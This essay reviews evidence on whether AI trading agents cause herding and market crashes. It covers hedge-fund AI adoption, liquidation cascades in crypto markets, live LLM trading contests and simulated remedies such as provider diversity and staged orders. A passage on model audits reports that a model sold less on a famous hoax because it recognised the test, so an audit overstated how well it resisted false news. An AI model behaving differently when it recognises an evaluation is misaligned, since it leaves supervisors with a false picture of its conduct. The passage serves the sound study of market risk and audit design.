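Hedge funds appear to have adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates adoption indirectly, by testing whether ChatGPT's readings of companies' conference calls with investors helped explain changes in hedge funds' quarterly holdings beyond what ordinary financial data explained. By this test, 21 percent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, more than 40 percent in 2023 and nearly 60 percent in 2024.

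Funds that relied more on ChatGPT earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percent a year higher. Trades that agreed with its signals earned 2.57 percent a quarter, compared with 0.35 percent for trades that disagreed. These returns give profit-seeking funds and their rivals the same reason to trade as the model suggests.

The measure cannot fully separate a fund that uses ChatGPT from one whose analysts read the same calls and reach the same conclusions. The 2022 figure looks high given that ChatGPT was available for only a month that year, although the model behind it was accessible earlier. However, a survey of fund managers showed a similar trend in adoption. Sheng and colleagues do not report whether adopters' trades became more alike, and quarterly holdings could not show whether funds sold on the same day.

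Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) compared funds with each other in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, using a sample that includes 7,896 US hedge funds. They counted a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices or generating trades. The returns of AI-driven funds had an average pairwise correlation of 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). These correlations imply at most about 48 effective decision-makers among AI-driven funds and about 8 among the others.

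This is the best direct comparison between AI-driven and conventional investors, and it contradicts the worry that AI makes funds alike. The result is not yet settled, because the August 2025 version of the same paper reported the opposite, that AI-driven funds moved together more than others did. Neither abstract explains the change.

Most of the data, which run from 2005 to 2024, also predate the wide use of LLMs. The older machine-learning systems in these funds often use a firm's own data and design, so they have less in common than two products built on the same foundation model. An average over many years is a poor guide to a crisis. In 2007, for example, quantitative funds moved together most when one of them apparently had to sell.

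AI-driven funds outperformed other funds by about half a percentage point a month before 2017, but by no significant margin afterwards. Either crowding or ordinary competition could explain the decline. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated also became steadily less profitable in the years before August 2007.

### Live contests between models

In public contests, LLMs trade in current markets, so their training data cannot contain the outcomes. Some contests use real money, while others only record what the trades would have earned. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, reviews several of them. In Alpha Arena, six leading models traded real money in crypto perpetuals, which are futures with no expiry date. Most lost money, and their stated confidence in a trade did not predict how well it did.

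Other contests suggest that agents do not all trade alike. In LiveTradeBench, each model kept a distinct and stable trading style. In Agent Market Arena, an agent's design affected its profit more than the model it ran on did.

In DeepFund, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, while the S&P 500 fell 6.9 percent. The eight losing agents might have held similar shares, or different shares that all fell with the market, and profit tables cannot show which. The contests are also far too small for the agents' orders to move prices, so they provide no evidence on feedback between orders and prices.

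### Measuring herding among real traders

Economists have a standard way to test whether traders crowd onto the same side. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced it in a 1992 study of US pension funds. For each share and period, the LSV measure is

H = |p − p̄| − A

where p is the fraction of traders in that share who bought it, p̄ is the average of that fraction across all shares, and A is the value that |p − p̄| would have on average if everyone chose independently. A is needed because small groups often look one-sided by chance.

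Suppose ten agents trade a share and eight buy, while across all shares half of the traders are buyers. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Ten independent traders would produce an average gap of 0.12, and subtracting that gives an H of about 0.18. If 80 of 100 agents bought, the gap would still be 0.3, but chance would account for only 0.04 of it and H would be 0.26. The pension funds in the 1992 study had an average H of 0.027, which indicates little herding.

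The measure cannot distinguish agents copying each other from agents responding to the same signal. It also misses movements in or out of the whole market, because it subtracts the average across all shares. If every agent sold every share on the same day, p and p̄ would both be zero, and so would H. A supervisor worried about a general sell-off would also need to track the proportion of agents selling and the correlation between their positions from day to day.

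None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* had applied the LSV herding measure or position correlations to live agent trading, or recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. Market participants consulted by the International Monetary Fund ranked herding among the top risks of AI, but this is their opinion, and the reviewed studies had not made the measurements that could test it.

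The same gap makes it hard to blame AI agents for any particular fall in prices in 2026. A market drop while many people were using AI is weak evidence that agents caused it, because human investors and older algorithms respond to the same news. Strong evidence would need to include records of which accounts sold, which of those an AI agent controlled, and how much more the agent-controlled accounts sold than other traders did.

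### How much trading AI agents do

Older algorithms already do much of the trading. High-frequency traders accounted for about half of E-mini volume in the worst seconds of the 2010 crash. These programs follow rules or statistical models that firms write for themselves, and most don't use LLMs. The share of trading that is "automated" or "algorithmic" is therefore weak evidence about AI agents.

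Estimates of AI use by hedge funds depend on the definition. AI-driven hedge funds made up about 2.7 percent of the funds in Chen, Sialm and Xu's sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1 percent of US hedge-fund assets. These figures exclude funds that use AI only for research, which may be why Sheng and colleagues' estimate of nearly 60 percent is so much higher.

He cites surveys in which more than 40 percent of small investors use generative AI for investment decisions. Yet their trading volume fell by only about 6 percent when ChatGPT went down. Both figures could be right if many users consult a chatbot occasionally, or decide on their trades well before placing them. The 6 percent probably underestimates AI's role, because some users could switch to another chatbot during an outage. It also describes 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used these tools.

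The fund data and the outage studies don't measure trading by autonomous agents or record how much money such agents control. This live evidence therefore can't yet narrow the range of market shares that Kohli had to assume.

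## Crypto liquidation spirals

Khandani and Lo had to infer forced selling from prices to explain the losses of August 2007, but in crypto markets much of it is directly visible. Trading never closes, so borrowers have no overnight break in which to find cash when prices fall. Leverage is also high. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their own money, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Software closes losing positions automatically. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes how the exchange Hyperliquid publishes its rules for these closures and runs them on a public ledger, so anyone can look up which positions it closed and when.

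Other exchanges publish less data. Binance, the largest, no longer releases records of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) therefore uses indirect measures, such as the total value of open contracts, to study Binance's part in several crashes.

### Perpetual futures

Most leveraged crypto trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A "long" trader gains when the price rises, and a "short" trader gains when it falls. Each puts up margin worth a fraction of the position.

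Suppose a trader puts up $10 to take a $100 long position when the price is 100, which is tenfold leverage. The exchange requires the trader's stake to stay above a maintenance margin, here 0.5 percent of the position's current value. At a price of P the stake is 10 + (P − 100), so the exchange closes the position when

10 + (P − 100) = 0.005P

which gives P = 90/0.995, or about 90.5. With fivefold leverage the liquidation price would be about 80.4, and with fiftyfold leverage about 98.5.

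The exchange has to sell before the price falls to 90, where the trader's stake is zero. In a thin market it may not be able to. If it sells at 88, the trader's $10 is gone and the exchange is $2 short of what it owes traders on the other side. An insurance fund covers such gaps, and exchanges can build it up with margin left over from liquidations at better prices.

When the fund runs short, the exchange closes profitable traders' positions, a process called auto-deleveraging. In the example, the exchange could close someone's short position at 90 although the market price is 88. That trader makes $10 instead of $12, and the difference covers the shortfall. Most exchanges multiply each trader's profit by their leverage and close the positions of those with the highest scores first. Chitra traces this formula to the exchange BitMEX in 2016 and estimates that venues using it handle well over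 95 percent of trading in perpetual futures. Other exchanges rank traders by profit or leverage alone, or choose at random, according to *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026).

Auto-deleveraging limits a cascade because closing a long against a short puts no sell order on the market. But it can also create new sellers. If a trader owns $100 of a coin and has shorted $100 of futures as protection, closing the short exposes them to the falling price, and they may sell the coin. Chitra proved that no auto-deleveraging rule can always keep an exchange solvent, preserve its revenue and treat traders fairly at once.

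### Loans on a blockchain

Crypto owners can also borrow from lending services such as Aave and Compound, where a program on a blockchain holds the collateral and enforces the terms. The program tracks each borrower's health factor, which *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) describes as the key measure of how close a loan is to liquidation. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, is the general name for financial services that run as programs on a blockchain.) With one type of collateral,

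health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) / debt

Anyone may liquidate a loan when its health factor falls below 1. The health factor is the value of the collateral multiplied by the liquidation threshold, divided by the debt. Suppose a borrower deposits $10,000 of the cryptocurrency ether, the threshold is 0.8 and the debt is $7,000. The health factor is 1.14. If ether falls 15 percent, the collateral is worth $8,500 and the health factor drops to 0.97. With a 5 percent liquidation bonus, an outsider can now repay $3,500 of the debt and receive $3,675 of ether. The borrower is left with $4,825 of ether, $3,500 of debt and a health factor of 1.10.

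The liquidation bonus encourages outsiders to act quickly, but it does harm if they act late. Once the collateral is worth less than 1.05 times the debt, each liquidation removes a larger share of the collateral than of the debt, so the health factor falls and more liquidation follows. In this example, that happens after ether falls 26.5 percent. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) gives a case in which a liquidation lowers the health factor from 0.82 to 0.80.

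Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquidations*, examined the lending service Compound and warned that borrowers felt falsely secure because they assumed stablecoins would always hold their $1 target. Qin and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, covered four services that made up over 85 percent of lending on the Ethereum blockchain. They found that the rewards were enough to attract liquidators, but that the rules let liquidators buy more discounted collateral than necessary, at the borrowers' expense.

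In *Systemic Fragility in Decentralized Markets* (2022), Lehar and Parlour studied Aave and Compound. Some liquidators pay with flash loans, which they must repay within the same transaction, so they have to sell the collateral at once. They found that these sales moved prices, which a spiral requires. *DeFi Leverage* (Heimbach and Huang, 2024) found that borrowers' overall leverage was typically between 1.4 and 1.9, far below what futures exchanges allow. The largest users took more, and higher leverage left more debt close to liquidation.

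A lending program gets its prices from an outside feed called a price oracle. If the oracle takes prices from one thinly traded market, a brief glitch there can cause sound loans to be liquidated. Some lenders have avoided this by fixing a stablecoin's price at $1 in the program. A fall in the coin's market price then triggers no forced selling, but borrowers can abandon loans whose collateral has lost its value, leaving the lenders with the loss. After several stablecoins failed in November 2025, an early study found that public lending markets had negligible exposure, but a broader scan in *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) found far greater exposure.

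### A ladder of liquidations

Suppose three groups of traders hold long positions in one coin, which trades at 100. The exchange will liquidate the first group at 95, the second at 92 and the third at 89. Each liquidation sells $30 million of the coin, and every $10 million sold lowers the price by 1.

Suppose three groups of leveraged traders face liquidation when a coin's price falls to 95, 92 and 89, and each group's forced sales lower the price by 3. Bad news that takes the price from 100 to 95 triggers the first group, whose sales take it to 92. That triggers the second group, whose sales trigger the third, and the price ends at 86. The coin has fallen by 14, of which the news caused only 5. If the news had taken the price only to 95.1, there would have been no liquidations and no further fall.

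| Sales that lower the price by 1 | Groups liquidated | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3 | 86 |
| $11 million | 1 | 92.3 |
| $20 million | 1 | 93.5 |

With twice the depth, the first group's sales lower the price by only 1.5, to 93.5, and the second group is safe. Even 10 percent more depth would have protected it. The ladder is this sensitive to depth because the feedback strength between rungs is exactly 1, so each fall of 3 triggers sales that cause another fall of 3. At the original depth, the price stops falling at 86 only because no positions are left to liquidate.

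The spacing of the liquidation levels matters as much as the total value of the positions. If the second group's level were 91 instead of 92, the fall would stop at 92, even though the same $90 million of positions were at risk. The fall would also stop early, at 93.8, if the exchange absorbed 60 percent of each group's position and sold only the rest.

Traders who buy at the same time with the same leverage have the same liquidation price, so a fall to that price triggers forced sales of all their positions together. If AI agents tend to buy together and use the same leverage, they could therefore make liquidation spirals more dangerous without ever choosing to sell.

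### 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, the US administration announced large tariffs on Chinese imports without warning. Bitcoin dropped 18 percent from its record high, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). This was far more than on any earlier day. An estimate quoted in *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) puts the number of affected accounts at about 1.6 million.

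Liquidation totals count the full value of the positions closed, as EconoTimes' *Crypto Liquidations Close Leveraged Positions When Margin Falls Short* (2026) explains, so the $19 billion is not the amount that traders lost. A $10,000 position with tenfold leverage counts as $10,000, although the trader put up only $1,000.

The timeline below draws on liquidation figures from the data site CoinGecko, the Binance incidents listed in Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), which uses Hyperliquid's records.

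| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50–21:30 | Exchanges liquidate $6.93 billion of positions | CoinGecko |
| 21:15 | $3.21 billion of this happens within one minute | CoinGecko |
| 21:16–21:21 | Hyperliquid auto-deleverages winning accounts in waves (about $2.05 billion over the day) | *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* |
| 21:18 | Some transfers between customers' accounts at Binance stall | Datawallet |
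| 21:20 | Order books are at their thinnest, and some little-traded coins briefly sell for almost nothing | Datawallet |
| 21:36–22:15 | Binance's reference prices for three collateral tokens drift away from prices elsewhere | Datawallet |

Binance customers could use USDe, a stablecoin issued by Ethena, as margin, along with BNSOL and WBETH, which represent other coins. USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance but stayed near $1 in trading on blockchains, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*. Binance valued these tokens from its own order book, so when buyers disappeared from it, the tokens lost value as collateral. Customers who had used them as margin could then face liquidation even if their positions had not moved against them. Brave New Coin's *USDe Depeg on Binance* (2025) raises the possibility that someone exploited this weakness in a coordinated attack, but nobody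 has proved it.

Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, blamed a Binance promotion that paid 12 percent a year on USDe. Xu argued that it encouraged people to borrow against their USDe, buy more of it and borrow again. Binance disputes this account. It acknowledged technical problems, paid affected customers about $283 million and later added $300 million, plus $100 million in cheap loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

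The order of events suggests that USDe was not the main cause. Binance's compensation period began at 21:36, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. The worst minute had passed 21 minutes earlier, and the $6.93 billion wave was over. USDe may have started to slip before 21:36, and its fall probably prolonged the crash by reducing the value of people's collateral, but the tariff news and the first wave of liquidations came earlier.

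Buyers also withdrew. Market makers earn money by buying on one exchange and selling on another, and the stalled transfers at Binance would have made that harder. Auto-deleveraging may also have driven some of them out by closing one side of their hedged positions. Hyperliquid used it more than 40 times in about ten minutes. Chitra compared the result with what simpler rules would have produced and estimated that profitable traders gave up between $45 million and $51.7 million more than was needed to cover the losses.

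### How strong the feedback was

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses public records from the exchange Hyperliquid to measure feedback strength in bitcoin futures during a crash. In its first 30 minutes, each 1 percent fall in the price triggered about $59 million of forced sales on the order book, and sales of that size lowered the price by about 0.2 percent. Feedback strength was therefore about 0.2, which enlarges a fall by a quarter. At other times that weekend, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

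On these figures, October 2025 was a huge shock to a highly leveraged market with few buyers rather than a runaway chain reaction. About 88 percent of the forced selling came in the first half hour, a pattern that a single sweep through existing liquidation levels would also produce.

One reason to think the true feedback was stronger is that Hyperliquid's backstop, a vault that takes over positions the market can't absorb, took 63 percent of the forced selling. In the worst minute, at 21:19, the vault took $576 million and only $64 million reached the order book. If the market had had to absorb everything at the same price impact, feedback strength would have been about 0.5, enough to double a fall. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a vault have stronger feedback, but they don't publish enough data to check. The Defiant reported that the vault earned more than $40 million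 that day, which suggests that forced sales had pushed prices below where they soon settled.

Second, the measurement covers only Hyperliquid, but bitcoin trades at nearly the same price on every exchange. A forced sale on Binance lowers the price on Hyperliquid and can trigger liquidations there. As Garcia Seuma acknowledges, the Hyperliquid figure does not capture the whole loop.

The third reason is that one of the cross-checks counts any rounds of the cascade in the first 30 minutes as part of the original shock. Garcia Seuma divided total forced sales after the crash began ($733 million) by those in the first 30 minutes ($644 million) and got 1.14, which implies a feedback strength of about 0.12. But software liquidates a position within seconds, so a cascade can go through many rounds in 30 minutes.

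Garcia Seuma also compared seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. Price impact rose in all seven, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.5 in estimates for Binance. Prices quoted on Hyperliquid for six major contracts implied larger increases, by a factor of 3.2 to 9.1. Coins that normally move separately fell together, so owning several offered little protection.

Neither leverage before a crash nor the thinness of the market predicted the crash's severity. That fits the ladder, in which the outcome depends on exactly where the liquidation levels lie. Researchers could test this with a full map of those levels, but Hyperliquid's log of individual trades begins only in May 2025, so it covers only one of the seven crashes, the one in October 2025.

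### The crash of December 2026

Bitcoin fell further in early December 2026 than in October 2025, but exchanges liquidated much less. It dropped 29 percent in four days, from $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 on 5 December (Berkowitz, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, 2026). On 3 December it lost 13.66 percent, its sharpest daily fall since the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Loses 13.66% in Sharpest Daily Slide Since FTX Collapse*, 2026).

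In the 24 hours to early 5 December, exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion, the fifth-largest total on record according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026). The total was about a fifth of October 2025's. Traders may have been using less leverage, or the slower fall may have given them time to add collateral or close their positions before they were liquidated.

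Daodu (2026), in *Was Bitcoin's Crash Driven More by Leverage Than Direct Selling?*, cites figures from the crypto firm DWF, which counted $10.2 billion of net selling in futures and only $113 million in the market for bitcoin itself. These figures do not show that forced selling drove the fall, because the net sellers of futures include people betting on a further fall or protecting coins they owned, as well as traders whose positions an exchange was closing.

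The December crash is too recent for the kind of analysis Garcia Seuma did for October 2025. None of these reports attributes any of the selling to AI agents.

### Bots that follow fixed rules

Software did most of the forced selling in both crashes, but that is not evidence about AI. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) separates three levels of automation. Rule-bound bots watch a blockchain and act when a condition is met. AI-assisted tools interpret data or suggest trades, while people or scripts carry them out. Autonomous agents decide for themselves and sign transactions.

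Exchange liquidation engines follow fixed rules, as do most of the bots that compete for liquidation bonuses on lending services. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* describes a bot on Aave that submitted 14,333 transactions trying to time a liquidation, 99.05 percent of which failed. LLMs are too slow to compete. Wu (2026) notes in *AIDA* that winning bots respond within milliseconds, while a request to a commercial LLM takes several seconds.

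Wu used AI outages to test whether crypto bots depend on AI, as the ChatGPT studies did for share trading. The study covers 5 million trades by 8,516 Ethereum addresses and hundreds of outages between January 2025 and October 2026. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of addresses releasing a new trading bot fell by a third, but existing bots that profit from price differences traded as much as usual. Operators evidently use AI to write the bots and not to run them.

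Liquidations were the exception, falling during outages to between a fifth and a half of their number at comparable times. This could mean that some liquidators need AI while they trade. However, liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, so a few busy days in the comparison periods could produce the same gap. The drop also did not reliably begin and end with the outages. Wu leaves the question open.

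Even if liquidators used AI, the effect on cascades would be limited, because the lending program's rules decide which loans can be liquidated and the bots mostly compete over who collects the bonus. In the third quarter of 2026, the 50 busiest addresses carried out 92 percent of the liquidations Wu counted. Shared software could matter more if those bots all failed at once, because loans would then go unliquidated until the collateral no longer covered them.

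### What LLM agents have done

No published study has identified LLM agents among the accounts that sold in October 2025 or December 2026. Blockchain records show what a wallet did, but not whether a person, a script or an LLM made the decision. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started from 1,900 AI-labelled crypto projects and examined in detail ten prominent ones that advertised AI investment agents. Only three actively traded pooled funds, and even where the wallets were public, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the trades were autonomous.

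The agents that could be measured were also too small to have contributed noticeably to the $19 billion of liquidations in October 2025. Seven weeks later, at the end of November, a service with 30,000 agents managed $6.9 million, and the best-known trading agent, Eliza, managed about $139,000. Other, unlabelled agents may have been larger.

The number of agents has grown since then. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), more than 170,000 had registered under a common identity standard by May 2026, and most of the applications on one of the standard's three blockchains were related to trading. The register could eventually help researchers match wallets to agents, but anyone can register, and an entry does not prove that an LLM controls the money.

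*The AI Monoculture Problem*, a post by Noda on a company blog, claims that about 15,000 AI agents tried to withdraw from one pool of funds within three seconds in February 2026, causing $400 million of liquidations. The post cites no source and does not name the pool, the blockchain or the day. It also puts the money in decentralised finance at over $4 trillion, although all cryptocurrencies together were worth $1.69 trillion on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Liquidations Hit $3.62 Billion as Market Cap Drops 15.6%* (2026).

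One small market provides good wallet-level evidence of LLM agents trading together. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a 21-day contest that their own company ran in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, each run by an agent. They could set preferences with sliders and written instructions, but only the agents could choose trades. All the agents ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and traded 12 newly created joke coins. The agents could not communicate with each other.

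On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within one hour. Every purchase raised the volume and price trend that other agents saw when they next checked the market. In the largest wave of selling, agents made 438 sales of one coin, typically 9.5 seconds apart. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same coin within ten minutes.

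That threshold is low. If about half of the roughly 300,000 recorded actions were sales, the average was about four sales of each coin every ten minutes, so ten sales is not far from ordinary activity. The one-hour rush is stronger evidence because it involved 45 percent of the agents, but there is no human comparison for it, and people also pile into joke coins. Barton and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they think the shared model, prompt and market data probably all contributed.

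In the same contest, agents running on one model often traded in opposite directions. In 93 percent of trades, other agents took the opposite side of the same coin within the same five minutes. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, attribute this to different settings, instructions and existing holdings. They also found that the agents' portfolios became more alike over the three weeks, with the average overlap between two portfolios rising from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical holdings.

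That second paper also covers a later group of agents, which traded perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices from June to August 2026. Most traded with pretend money. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same Qwen model. The agents were long in about 78 percent of the positions they opened, compared with 60 percent for a matched group of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. Their typical leverage was five times and did not change with volatility, even though the most volatile sixth of markets was nearly six times as volatile as the calmest sixth.

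The leverage came mainly from a risk slider and the users' instructions. The agents' choice of coins depended partly on the screen, which showed a short list of the coins that had moved the most. They picked coins on this list five times as often as chance would predict. They bought the third-ranked gainer, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not. Changing the model would not necessarily remove this shared response, since agents on another model would read the same list.

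If thousands of agents with these habits buy whatever is on the list, all with fivefold leverage, their liquidation prices will be close together, about 20 percent below the purchase price. In this group, 205 of 6,400 positions were liquidated, and they accounted for 74 percent of total losses. Most of the 205 belonged to trend-following agents whose users had set them to trade as often as possible.

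A fixed rule that closed each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved results by an average of 0.39 percent per position. But if a large group of agents adopted the same rule, it would add a level of automatic selling only 2 percent below the price at which they all bought.

Another test suggests that copies of a model don't always choose the same trade. Barton and colleagues gave models the same market situation three times and required them to trade. The Qwen models changed the coin or the direction in 90 to 95 percent of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so in 35 percent. The choices were no better than chance, so the models may not have strongly favored any trade. They might agree more when prices are clearly falling.

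Neither group of agents could have produced a liquidation spiral. The contest agents moved prices but did not use leverage, so a fall in prices could not force them to sell. The Hyperliquid agents used leverage, but most of their trades were simulated and did not affect prices.

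## Measures to dampen cascades, and how well each has been tested

A cascade needs agents that make similar decisions, orders that arrive together, a market too thin to absorb them, and further selling once the price falls. A measure that weakens any of these should help. Researchers have tested most of the proposed measures only in simulations, mainly Kohli's model of automated savings portfolios and the stock market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*.

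For their simulation, Wang and Saxena prepared 108 snapshots of a market, showed each one three times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and recorded how often each model chose to buy or sell. Hundreds of simulated agents then traded one stock, buying and selling with the same probabilities. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes.

When an unsourced headline claimed that the company was under investigation over its accounts, Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, while DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, nearly always the whole position. When the price fell without a headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

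### Making decisions less alike

The most obvious remedy is to spread agents across more AI companies. Nagaraj and Lee argue for limiting shared dependence on any one foundation model before something goes wrong. They are concerned about a fault in the model itself, which would make all its copies do harm at once. In their theory, monitoring cannot replace this precaution when the harm is irreversible, because intervening while the agents are running does not change how often such faults occur. Trading losses are only partly irreversible. An exchange can hold back an order and a price can recover, but an investor who sells at the bottom makes the loss permanent.

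Kohli tested provider diversity by running pairs of simulated markets with the same clients, underlying prices and random draws, so that only provider diversity differed. Kohli again measured the tail loss, the five-day fall that the agents cause in the worst 1 percent of cases. Replacing today's lopsided market shares with ten equal providers changed the tail loss by 0 percent, with a margin of error of 5 points.

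Ross and colleagues also found no effect from providers, but they were measuring something else.

| Work | What it measures | Result for providers |
|---|---|---|
| Nagaraj and Lee | Total harm when a shared model fails | Adding agents does not dilute the harm, but sharing the model less does |
| Kohli | Market-wide fall caused by agents' trading | No change with ten equal providers |
| Ross and colleagues | Likeness of two models' trades, after removing their response to the price gap | No significant difference between same-company and other pairs (p = 0.28 and 0.39) |

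These results are compatible. Ross and colleagues tested whether changing provider produces different decisions, though they had only three same-company pairs to judge from. Kohli assumes that it does to some extent and finds that the index falls just as far, because disagreement about individual stocks mostly moves money from one stock to another. Kohli also tested the case of a single misled provider and found that the damage grew with that provider's share of agents, which supports Nagaraj and Lee. Provider diversity therefore looks like a reasonable protection against one provider's failure but a poor one against a general sell-off.

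Even where shared opinions drive selling, having more diverse providers has a limited effect. By Kohli's formula, going from today's concentration to a very large number of equal providers raises the effective number of decision-makers from 2.0 to 3.5. That shrinks their typical joint order by about a quarter and, under the square-root rule, the price move by about an eighth.

Kohli also suggests that model diversity would reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the results support this only weakly. Among agents with strong opinions, using ten equal model providers reduced the price distortions between stocks by 5 percent, with a margin of error of 3 points. Giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced these distortions by 15 percent but raised the market-wide tail loss by 17 percent.

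A mixture helps more if it includes a model that behaves differently under stress. In Wang and Saxena's market, a price fall that would have been 9.2 percent without agents grew to 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents, but to 12.8 percent when the agents were split among the three models. A third of the mixed group ran on Luna, which did not sell on falling prices. The mixture did not help against the fake headline, because all three models sold on it. The headline caused a crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5 percent, in every run with 400 agents.

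### Different instructions, data and audits

Wang and Saxena also gave the agents five investor personas, including a buy-and-hold saver, a day trader and a momentum trader, who follows trends. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the share of headline runs that ended in a crash dropped from about 92 to 4 percent, but with 400 agents every run still ended in a crash.

The personas also created a new danger. Luna agents with the standard instructions never sold on price alone, so they did not add to a large sale by someone else. When the agents had personas, those acting as momentum traders sold as prices fell, and every run crashed. Varying the instructions is therefore safe only if none of the variants makes agents follow the trend.

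Adding random noise to each agent's opinions is a cruder way to make agents differ. In Kohli's tests, the largest amount of noise made clients replace their portfolios more than 11 times a year instead of about once. It cost them the equivalent of 2.26 percentage points of return a year, and tail losses rose by 12 percent.

Another measure is to let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. When Wang and Saxena tested this rule, it eliminated the effect of the fake headline but did not change falls that began with prices. If the check failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs, about as often as with 200 unprotected agents.

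Real hoaxes would also be a harder test of the rule than the invented one was. Wang and Saxena replayed four that moved real markets, including the false Associated Press message of 2013. These hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking the source's name would probably not have caught any of them. A second outlet may also copy the first one's report.

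Supervisors could audit models before firms use them, for example by giving them the same situations and comparing their trades, as Ross and colleagues did. An audit can mislead if a model recognises the test. Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases when the false 2013 message named President Obama, and many of its replies mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96 percent of cases. Audits based on famous events would overstate how well models resist new false messages.

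Another kind of audit measures likeness from actual trades. Kohli proposes that each platform divide every client's net trade by its usual size and add up the results. If S is the sum over N clients on a given day, then

effective number of decision-makers = N² / (average of S²)

For 1,000 clients whose trades are independent, S² averages 1,000 and the effective number is 1,000. If S² averages 100,000 instead, the effective number is 10. Platforms need to share only the total, and they can add random noise to it to protect clients' privacy. In a simulation representing 100,000 clients, the estimate was off by 0.2 percent under the strictest privacy setting.

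Similarity between agents' trades is a poor guide to danger, since the correlation between them explained about 1 percent of the variation in later tail losses across 240 simulated markets. Wang and Saxena's snapshots were more informative because they showed whether each model buys or sells when the price drops, but they need many repetitions. The simulated policies were based on nine answers per situation. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned an ordinary large sale into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

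### Spreading out the orders

Agents that agree do less damage if they sell on different days. Kohli tested three ways of arranging this:

- Dispersed overlay settings give clients different volatility targets, loss limits and periods over which the software estimates risk. Suppose a simple rule makes everyone sell when estimated volatility passes 20 percent, and on one day it rises from 19 to 21. Everyone sells that day. If the limits are spread evenly between 15 and 25 percent, only a fifth of the clients do.
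- Staged orders divide a sale over several days, so new buyers have time to arrive.
- A participation limit caps the agents' combined trading for the day once it passes a set share of market volume.

The table shows the results when agents manage 5 percent of the market. The last column gives clients' return after a deduction for risk. The margins of error cover 95 percent of the likely range.

| Measure | Change in tail loss | Change in clients' risk-adjusted return (percentage points a year) |
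|---|---|---|
| Orders staged over 5 days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Orders staged over 10 days | −36% ± 10 | +0.54 ± 0.53 |
| Dispersed overlay settings | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Participation limit (starts at 20% of volume, caps at 10%) | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Dispersed settings, 5-day staging and the limit together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

On its own, the participation limit restricted trading on 14.6 percent of days. Combined with the other two measures, it did so on only 0.7 percent, because they had already spread out the selling. A tighter limit used alone cut tail losses by 59 percent but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

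The best measure depends on the rule that triggers the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, dispersed settings reduced tail losses by 65 percent and staging by 19 percent. When every agent had a loss limit, staging reduced them by 34 percent and dispersal by 8 percent, though the 8 percent could have been chance. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach the same loss limit on different days, so varying the limit adds little. Slower selling cannot do much about a rise in volatility that comes from the underlying market and reaches every agent at once. These results are the reverse of what Kohli's simplified theory suggested, because that theory considered only how agents react to price falls they cause themselves.

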